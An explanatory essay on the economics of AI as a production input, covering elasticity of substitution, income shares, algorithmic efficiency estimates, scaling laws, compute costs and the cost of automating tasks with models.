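# AI as one input to the economy: how algorithms, computing power and other inputs combine, and who gains

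## Inputs, output and how easily one input replaces another

Artificial intelligence (AI) is both a product and an input. Companies make it from computer chips, electricity, data, algorithms and the work of researchers, and other companies buy its services to make something else, such as software or legal advice. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) describe this process for the United States in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Chips and electricity yield computing power. Developers use part of it for research and training, which produces a trained model, and part to run models for customers. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that this computing power was worth about $219 billion in 2025. Most of what customers buy is an intermediate good in the national accounts, meaning something a business uses up while producing for someone else.

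The value of such an input depends on what its buyers combine it with. A program that drafts contracts in seconds is worth little to a law firm whose partners still need a week to check each draft. The same has long been true of computing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that computation kept getting cheaper rapidly throughout the slowdown in productivity growth that many countries have had since the mid-2000s. They infer that the cause of the slowdown more likely lies in what people use alongside computers, such as skills and the organisation of firms. How much an advance in AI is worth, and who gains from it, therefore depends on how easily AI can replace the other inputs.

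### Production functions, income shares and productivity

A production function is a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. The textbook version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, uses the standard assumptions: more of either input raises output, each extra unit of one input adds no more output than the unit before if the other input is fixed, and doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale).

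The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. In a competitive market each unit earns its marginal product, because a firm that paid a worker less would lose her to a rival, and a firm that had to pay her more would let her go. Under constant returns these payments add up exactly to total output. The labour share is the fraction that goes to workers (the wage times L, divided by Y), and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. In US private business, the labour share averaged 0.65 and the capital share 0.35 between 1950 and 2023, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026).

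Output can also grow faster than the inputs do. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in the quantities of labour and capital does not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in US private business outside farming, capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1% in 2025. Weighted by the long-run shares above, these give combined input growth of about 1.7%, which matches the Bureau's own figure. Output grew 2.6%, which leaves 0.9% for TFP growth, though the Bureau reports 0.8% because of rounding. Because TFP is a residual, it reflects more than technology. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an official US data page, lists efficiency improvements and returns to scale beside technological change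 among the influences on it. Annual TFP growth also fell from +3.9% in 2021 to −1.1% in 2022, so a single year's figure is not a reliable measure of AI's effect.

### The elasticity of substitution and the CES formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If AI services become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms then use 2% more AI per worker, σ is 2. John Hicks and Joan Robinson developed the measure independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Bicycle frames and wheels, an example from Trammell and Korinek, have a σ of zero because each frame needs two wheels, whatever wheels cost. When σ is infinite, buyers use whichever input is cheaper.

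The usual way to put σ into a production function is the CES function, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"). *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. Let X stand for AI services and Z for everything else that production needs, workers and equipment and management included. Then

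Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The inner exponent, (σ−1)/σ, determines how much output can grow as X increases. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a very large X makes the first term shrink towards zero, and further increases in X add almost nothing. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and the first term can grow without limit. Each ½ in the formula is a weight. The Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* gives the general form, with weights θ and 1−θ, which can differ. When X and Z both equal 1, the weights are also the income shares. The outer exponent reverses the inner one, so output doubles when both inputs double. At σ = 1 the outer exponent would require division by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches Y = X^½ × Z^½, known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

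X measures the services delivered, regardless of what produced them. It can rise tenfold because there are ten times as many chips, or because better algorithms let existing chips deliver ten times as much.

### A tenfold increase in AI services

Start with X = Z = 1. Output is then 1 whatever σ may be. Now raise X to 10 and leave Z alone. With σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8

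With σ = 1, output is the square root of 10, about 3.2. With σ = 2, it is (½√10 + ½)², about 4.3. The same advance in AI adds about 80% to output when σ = 0.5 and 330% when σ = 2. La Grandville and Solow (2016) argue more generally in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* that a higher σ expands what an economy can produce, other things equal.

With σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 2. A thousandfold increase in X brings it to 1.998, because the term for X is then close to zero and the fixed quantity of Z sets the limit. Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling is about 1.35 at σ = 0.3 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Calling AI and labour "complements" is therefore not very informative without a value for σ.

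The value of σ hardly matters for small improvements. A 10% increase in X raises output by 4.8% if σ is 0.5 and by 4.9% if σ is 2. Two economists who disagree completely about σ could therefore agree about the effects of a decade of modest progress. Their predictions would differ noticeably only if one input grew much faster than the others, which the AI industry expects to happen.

### Who earns the gain

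In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns its marginal product. For this formula, that is ½(Y/X)^(1/σ) for X and ½(Y/Z)^(1/σ) for Z. Multiplying each by the quantity of that input gives how income is divided between X and Z.

| Case | Output | Income to owners of X | Income to owners of Z | Share of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (X = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| X = 10, σ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 1.65 | 9% |
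| X = 10, σ = 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 50% |
| X = 10, σ = 2 | 4.33 | 3.29 | 1.04 | 76% |

Abundance of one input can enrich the owners of another. In the σ = 0.5 case, when the supply of AI services (X) rises tenfold, their owners' income falls to a third of what it was. The income of the owners of Z more than triples, although they supply no more than before. This happens because the price of a unit of X falls from 0.50 to less than 0.02, while the price of a unit of Z rises from 0.50 to 1.65. The price of X relative to Z falls a hundredfold, but the ratio of X to Z rises only tenfold.

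La Grandville and Solow give this as the standard result since Hicks: of two inputs, the one that grows faster gains income share if σ is above 1 and loses it if σ is below 1. Trammell and Korinek illustrate it with food, which other goods replace poorly. When food was scarce, people spent a larger part of their incomes on it. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel and the shares stay constant. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) presents these fixed shares as a limitation that the CES function overcame.

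Computers look like a case of σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the quantity of computing power grew enormously over the period. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain how this happens with automated goods in general. As the price of these goods falls, demand for them rises only a little, so their share of total spending shrinks. Their model has many goods and tasks, rather than the two inputs in the example here, but the same logic applies.

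The owners of X can earn more even when their share of income falls. At σ = 0.8, the tenfold increase cuts the share of X from 50% to 36%, but output grows to about 2.7 times its original level, so the owners of X earn nearly twice what they did before. If X is AI, its developers would lose much of their income at σ = 0.5 but do well at σ = 0.8, even though AI is a complement in both cases.

With only two inputs and constant returns, more of one never lowers what the other earns, so the word "substitute" is similarly misleading if it suggests that Z's owner must lose. In the table, Z earns 1.04 when σ is 2, about twice what it earned at the start. Z would still earn 0.50 even if X and Z were perfect substitutes.

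Studying wages requires splitting Z into its parts, and that reassurance then no longer holds. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has three inputs: physical capital, labour and AI. Labour and AI form a bundle, which is combined with physical capital. More AI then raises the wage only if σ between physical capital and the bundle is larger than σ between labour and AI multiplied by physical capital's income share. When labour and AI are substitutes with σ = 2, the threshold is about 0.67. Below it, the bundle cannot easily replace physical capital, so the gain from extra AI goes to the owners of that capital, who may be landlords or machine owners, and wages fall.

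### What the example leaves out

The table assumes competition. Suppose one company owned all of X and could supply it at no cost. With σ = 0.5, its income would peak at 0.50 when it sold one unit, so it would withhold the other nine and output would stay at 1. With σ = 2, its income would rise with every unit, so it would sell all ten. Market power can therefore reduce the total gain as well as change how it is divided, and the reduction is largest where AI is a complement.

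The example also leaves out time. It holds Z at 1 while Z's pay triples, which could hardly last, because people would train for the well-paid work and investors would build the scarce equipment. If Z also reached 10, output would be 10 at any σ and the two sides would again split it evenly. But such adjustments are slow. Jones observes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. The value of σ also depends on the time horizon. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, capital replaces labour more easily when firms can automate more tasks than when the set of automated tasks is fixed. An advance might therefore appear to have a σ of 0.5 in its first years and a higher one later.

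Finally, the formula has one output and leaves out what customers want. *AI and jobs* criticises the whole family of models for ignoring the demand side. La Grandville and Solow offer the partial answer that when buyers switch towards goods that use more capital, the effect is much like substituting capital for labour directly. This covers existing goods but not new ones, and AI spending shows why new goods matter. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the price of a given quality of AI answers fell by about 94% a year. Spending on AI computing power still grew by about 144% a year, whereas in the σ = 0.5 example it would have fallen.

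Those figures do not establish that σ for AI is above 1, although fitting them to the two-input formula would give that result. Newer models do things that older ones could not do at any price, so part of the growth in spending reflects new uses. Korinek and McKelvey also assume that about half of the computing power goes to research and training, which developers pay for in the hope of later sales. Their quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value they call uncertain. They do expect AI to differ from earlier computing, which created value only through human time and attention. If AI comes to replace labour across most cognitive work, σ will have changed, and a formula that holds it constant can describe the economy before or after the change, but not during it.

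## How computing power, algorithms, data and researchers produce a capable model

AI services come from trained models, which have their own production function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress: compute (computing power, counted in arithmetic operations), algorithms and data. Researchers are a fourth input, but they affect the model only through the other three.

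### From first experiments to a finished model

Most of the computing happens before the run that produces the released model. Researchers test ideas on small models, generate artificial training text and train models that their company never sells. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute that year, while the two Chinese companies spent $141 million and $216 million over one-year periods. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

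Staff use the experiments to choose the algorithm, which includes the design of the neural network, the rule for adjusting it during training, and how to divide the budget between a larger model and more data. They also collect and filter the training text. In the main run, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses the convention that this takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens.

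Post-training, the later stage of training, makes the model useful, and developers have moved towards it. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The total cost of developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably still rose.

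Returns also diminish in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuning experiments that varied the amount of data, the number of training steps and the size of the model. They conclude that near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy, which can be fairly cheap.

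### What the inputs cost and how fast they grow

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The three figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from higher spending, and a smaller part from better chips.

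They have also run the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year and will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5×10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu's method gives a cost of roughly $0.9 billion, assuming chips that cost $2 an hour and run at 30% of their peak speed. The true cost is probably higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

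The companies' total bills are much larger. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and training compute, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff, data and everything else. Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These compute totals include the cost of serving customers.

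Data used to be nearly free. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about 9 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, according to Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). Some of that money pays for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces and problem sets used to train models.

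### Effective compute and how researchers measure it

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers express the gain as a multiplier on compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields, relative to a base year. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, efficiency rises from 1 to 2, and a developer with the same number of chips has twice the effective compute. If efficiency triples in a year while physical compute grows 5×, effective compute grows 15×.

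Researchers measure efficiency indirectly, as the progress that growth in compute does not explain, just as economists calculate total factor productivity. One method is to pick a level of capability and use the models that reached it over the years to measure how fast the compute required fell. The other is to fit a statistical model of capability, compute and time to all the data at once.

Most later work cites an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which mainly used the second method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that efficiency had improved about 3× a year, or 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. They had to assume that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the lead researcher, now says that assumption is clearly false and could have severely distorted the result in either direction.

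Newer estimates differ by more than a factor of 30, largely because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling prices of openly available models and removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale to compare models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures only how little computing power developers need to match a capability someone has already reached.

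| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Algorithms only, at fixed data and model size |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Public algorithms and data, tested on small models |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Pre-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Cost of running open models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6×, or 10× by direct comparison | Mostly pre-training |
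| Anson Ho | 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) | Best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 60× | Matching an existing capability |

Catching up takes less compute because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing capability but doesn't raise the highest capability anyone can reach, so MIRI's 60× is the wrong multiplier for a leading developer's compute.

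Small samples also widen the range of estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports direct comparisons ranging from 2× to 400× a year and describes the method as quite unreliable. It seems safe to say that efficiency at the frontier has grown several-fold a year, but I would not trust any narrower claim.

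A large part of this "algorithmic" progress may be better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it. They took one public training recipe and one public body of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. These gains overlap, since multiplying them gives about 44×, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. They also suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, because poor text harms large models less.

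### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula for effective compute treats efficiency and compute as separate factors, so a new algorithm should give the same percentage gain to a developer with ten chips as to one with ten thousand. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

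They first removed recent innovations from a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, the total stayed below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

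They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3× at 10^15 operations to 26× at 3×10^16, according to Anson Ho's reading of their results. It grew because error falls with a different exponent for each design. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute. The new design's efficiency multiplier is then proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If a and b are equal, the multiplier is constant. If b is 25% larger than a, a 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the multiplier ten times as large without any new invention.

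Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, their results account for a total gain of 3,360×. The switch to Transformers contributes 352×, and a better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7×. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady flow of new ideas could therefore be the delayed effect of these two changes as computers grew larger.

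The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, an improvement that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so relative to those the growth rate is zero.

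The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations to models trained with 10^22. Over that range, a small error in the exponents produces a large error in the estimate. Ho and colleagues had also let the exponents change over time in a version of their 2024 model and found the effect negligible. I give more weight to the experiments because they vary one thing at a time, while historical data mix the effects of better algorithms and larger budgets. But an experiment at larger scale could overturn the result.

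*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the product with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(efficiency, compute) × compute

If efficiency and compute are both 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 100 then adds nothing until compute rises too, whereas the ordinary formula would give 1,000. At that point algorithms and compute are perfect complements, like the bicycle frames and wheels in the previous section. The same work contains an objection to drawing pessimistic conclusions from this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found improvements that work at a fixed scale.

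### Trading model size against data

The clearest case of substitution inside model production is between a larger model and more data. A scaling law describes how the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, depends on the two:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other terms shrink as parameters (N) and tokens (D) increase, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. (A here is unrelated to algorithmic efficiency.)

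The elasticity of substitution σ follows from how D must change to keep L constant when N changes. With a = αA·N^(−α) and b = βB·D^(−β), increasing N by 1% lowers the loss by a/100, and increasing D by 1% lowers it by b/100.

1. If N rises by 1%, D can fall by a/b percent without changing the loss. The ratio D/N then falls by 1 + a/b percent.
2. The number of tokens that can replace one parameter is R = (a/N)/(b/D), which is proportional to D^(1+β)/N^(1+α). It falls by (1+α) + (1+β)·a/b percent.
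3. A buyer who minimises cost sets R equal to the relative price of parameters and tokens, so σ is the first percentage change divided by the second. Turned upside down, this gives

1/σ = [b(1+α) + a(1+β)] / (a + b)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 1+α and 1+β. Both exponents are positive, so σ is always below 1, and model size and data are complements. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which puts σ between 0.75 and 0.78. If the exponents were equal, the avoidable loss would have exactly the CES form, with σ = 1/(1+α).

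A developer pays for N × D operations, so each parameter costs more when it has to process more tokens. σ therefore describes what the technology permits, but it isn't enough on its own to predict how developers respond to a cheaper chip.

More training data can make up for a smaller model, but only within a short range. Take a model with the best split between size and data for its compute budget. With the Chinchilla exponents, a model half as large can match it with 2.4 times the data and about 20% more training compute. A model a quarter as large needs 11.5 times the data and 2.9 times the compute. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of data is enough. Developers willingly use extra data and compute to train a smaller model because it is cheaper to run for customers. Patel and Han write that leading models use up to 100 times more data relative to their size than the Chinchilla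 balance would suggest.

Later estimates of the exponents change σ only modestly. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the avoidable loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β), which is 0.154 for Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues report 0.093 from their own runs and cite a 2024 study by Tomer Porian and colleagues that found 0.092 to 0.106. These values imply a σ of about 0.83 to 0.84 if α and β are equal. If they differ, σ is slightly lower, so size and data remain complements in either case.

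Halving the avoidable loss, however, takes about 90 times the compute with an exponent of 0.154 and about 1,700 times with 0.093. The studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so part of the gap may come from how they measured loss. The exponents also describe how well models predict text as compute grows, and a modest fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability.

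### How much compute and researchers each contribute

A scaling law describes one type of model on one task. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to describe the whole field over five decades with a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

K is the computing capacity of the United States, estimated from official investment figures and the falling price of computation. L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. Y is measured separately by AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, two standard tests of language and image models, and an index constructed for the study from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

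With these exponents, 10% more researchers raise output by about 8%, while 10% more compute raises it by about 2%. Compute has still been the main driver, because it has grown much faster than the number of researchers. It doubled about every two years, which at an exponent of 0.2 doubles output every ten years, the rate at which papers and patents grew. The formula fits less well for the index of machine learning results, which doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing, which they had assumed to be constant, has risen. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

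The split between 0.2 and 0.8 comes from the US scientific research and development industry, not from data on AI. Pay accounts for about 80% of value added in that industry, and in a competitive market with a Cobb-Douglas function, each input's share of income equals its exponent. Leading AI developers divide their spending very differently. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and had at most $2.9 billion for everything other than compute. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, compute would have been 59% of the cost of making models. (The press figures may leave out pay in the form of shares, which could be large.) Either the industry average is a poor guide to AI companies, or the shares are not constant and the Cobb-Douglas form is wrong. The study assumes σ = 1 between compute and researchers and cannot test this assumption. The actual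 value matters most when AI starts to do the research itself.

Douglas and Verstyuk also find it remarkable that their exponent of 0.2 is close to the exponents of about 0.1 in scaling laws. I doubt the similarity means much, because an exponent depends on the scale used for output, and the scale for patents is unrelated to the scale for a model's loss.

### What limits each input now

Chips are the most visible shortage. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this was not buying enough compute to meet demand. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. The processors themselves were less of a constraint.

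The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5× a year, while training compute grows about 5×. A developer's compute can grow faster than the supply only if the developer takes a larger share of it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew 5× a year and the world's grew 2.5×, OpenAI would need all of the world's AI compute within about three years. Developers are reserving capacity well in advance. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing lists $630 billion of infrastructure commitments, 70% of which the company cannot cancel.

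Power and buildings take longer to obtain than money. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 30% of peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. A single run of that size is therefore no longer the difficulty, but experiments and paying customers compete for the same machines.

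Stricter filtering improves the quality of training data but leaves less of it. Most of the public collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl. They did not test whether synthetic text can extend the supply without making models worse. Reinforcement learning instead needs practice tasks, which are slow to build for jobs whose results are hard to check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

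The contribution of experienced staff is the hardest input to measure. Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributes 14% to 18% of the differences in performance between models to the company that made them, after allowing for compute and for progress that everyone shares. Among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much from the same compute as others. At the frontier, compute matters far more. Part of the companies' advantage is probably knowledge of what works at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Few people have learned to predict which ideas will hold up, because only a handful of companies can afford large training runs.

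## What it takes to turn a trained model into finished work

A trained model is a file of numbers, and it produces nothing until somebody runs it. Each run uses computing power, called inference compute, and a person often needs to check the output, correct it or throw it away. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer trains a model once and then gains from every extra copy it runs, though chips limit how many copies it can run.

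### How many AI workers a stock of chips supports

Let one "AI worker" mean enough running copies of a model to do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the model can handle. The number of AI workers is then

N = E × C / c

C is the inference compute available per day, and c is the compute one AI worker needs with a base year's algorithms. E is algorithmic efficiency, a multiplier like the one in effective compute, but for running models instead of training them.

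A company with 1,000 units of compute a day can run 100 AI workers if each needs 10 units a day. Doubling its chips would let it run 200, and tripling the efficiency of its algorithms would let it run 300. Doing both would let it run 600, because the better algorithms also run on the new chips. Each improvement makes the other more valuable, since an extra chip supports three times as many workers once efficiency has tripled.

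Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this product to count AI researchers and likens efficiency gains to population growth. New capabilities instead mean that the same AI workers are spread over more kinds of task. Tadepalli estimates that inference efficiency grows about 2.5× a year, based on pooling the roughly 3× a year in *The Price of Progress* with three estimates from training. This growth may have a limit. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, assumes that efficiency can never exceed 100,000 times its 2025 level.

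Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts real numbers into the formula for 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 needs perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. Combined with a separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages, this gives about 19 trillion tokens a day. The remaining step is to divide by the tokens in one person's working day, and here the estimates scatter:

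- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. That implies 80 million AI workers.
- GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That implies 2.4 to 24 million.

Epoch AI estimates 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which divides total compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if models reach expert level at today's running costs. The weak point in all of these figures is c, which varies by task and is undefined for tasks that no model can do, so 7 million AI workers could not fill 7 million jobs.

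### When the machine gets the task

A company gives a task to the machine when the machine's cost per acceptable result is below the worker's. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, write out what that cost includes. Suppose a person takes one hour over the task and earns w. The machine needs k units of compute at base-year efficiency, retries included, and compute costs p per unit. A person also spends v hours reviewing and correcting the result. The machine is cheaper if

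p × k / E + w × v < w

which rearranges to

k < E × (1 − v) × w / p

The right-hand side is the cutoff below which a task needs little enough compute for the machine to do it. People do the rest. Doubling efficiency raises the cutoff as much as halving the price of compute, and higher wages raise it too. But if review and correction take as long as doing the task (v = 1), the cutoff is zero, and the machine would not be worth using even if compute were free.

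These invented numbers illustrate how the parts of the cost compare. A person does a task for $60. A model attempt costs $2 and checking it costs $10. In 30% of cases the attempt fails and a person redoes the whole task, which adds 0.3 × $60 = $18 on average. The expected cost is $30, half the cost of using only a person.

| Change | Attempt | Checking | Redoing | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
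| Start | $2 | $10 | $18 | $30 | – |
| Price of the attempt halves | $1 | $10 | $18 | $29 | 3% |
| Checking time halves | $2 | $5 | $18 | $25 | 17% |
| Failures fall to 10% | $2 | $10 | $6 | $18 | 40% |

Human time accounts for $28 of the $30, so cheaper compute would save little, and the model's reliability matters far more. The company would pay up to $14 an attempt, seven times the original price, for a model that fails only 10% of the time.

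Letting the model try again can also be cheaper than redoing the task by hand. A second attempt costs $12, including the check, and saves $60 if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 20%. If that chance were still 70%, one retry would cut the expected cost to $21. But tasks that failed once are probably harder than average, and the model may be unable to do some of them.

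The example assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the company $1,000, the expected cost rises to about $58 and nearly all of the saving disappears.

### Doing part of a task or all of it

A company can let a model do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Li and colleagues studied how much of a task companies should automate, using computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups, with between 2 and 500 categories to tell apart. They also surveyed 3,778 people about the error rates of human workers, and applied the results to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting luggage.

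To convert a model's accuracy into labour saved, Li and colleagues measured uncertainty. If a scan could show any of ten diseases, a model that narrows the ten to two leaves the radiologist much less to settle. They assume that human time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so the share of labour a model saves equals the share of the necessary reduction in uncertainty that it achieves.

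Each further reduction in error takes a larger increase in inputs, because error falls only as a power of each input. On a task with two categories, the part of the error that depends on training steps shrinks with roughly the 0.4th power of the number of steps. Halving it takes 5.7 times as many steps, and halving it again takes 32 times as many as at the start, yet the second halving saves only half as much labour as the first. Li and colleagues compared a small set-up with a medium one that had four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large. Labour saved rose from 35% to 75% on a task with 500 categories, but only from 80% to 91% on a task with two, where little was left to gain.

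If every company had to build its own system, automation would be cost-effective for only 10.8% of the wages paid for these visual tasks, with partial automation accounting for 8.4% and full automation for 2.4%. If a single system served the whole economy, full automation alone would account for 95.8%. This weakens the study's main claim, that partial automation is often the best long-run choice and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Accuracy is expensive, but a developer pays for most of it once, and revenue from a large enough market covers that cost. A language model that thousands of companies rent is closer to the shared case, while tasks that depend on one company's own records and rules are closer to the case where each company builds its own system.

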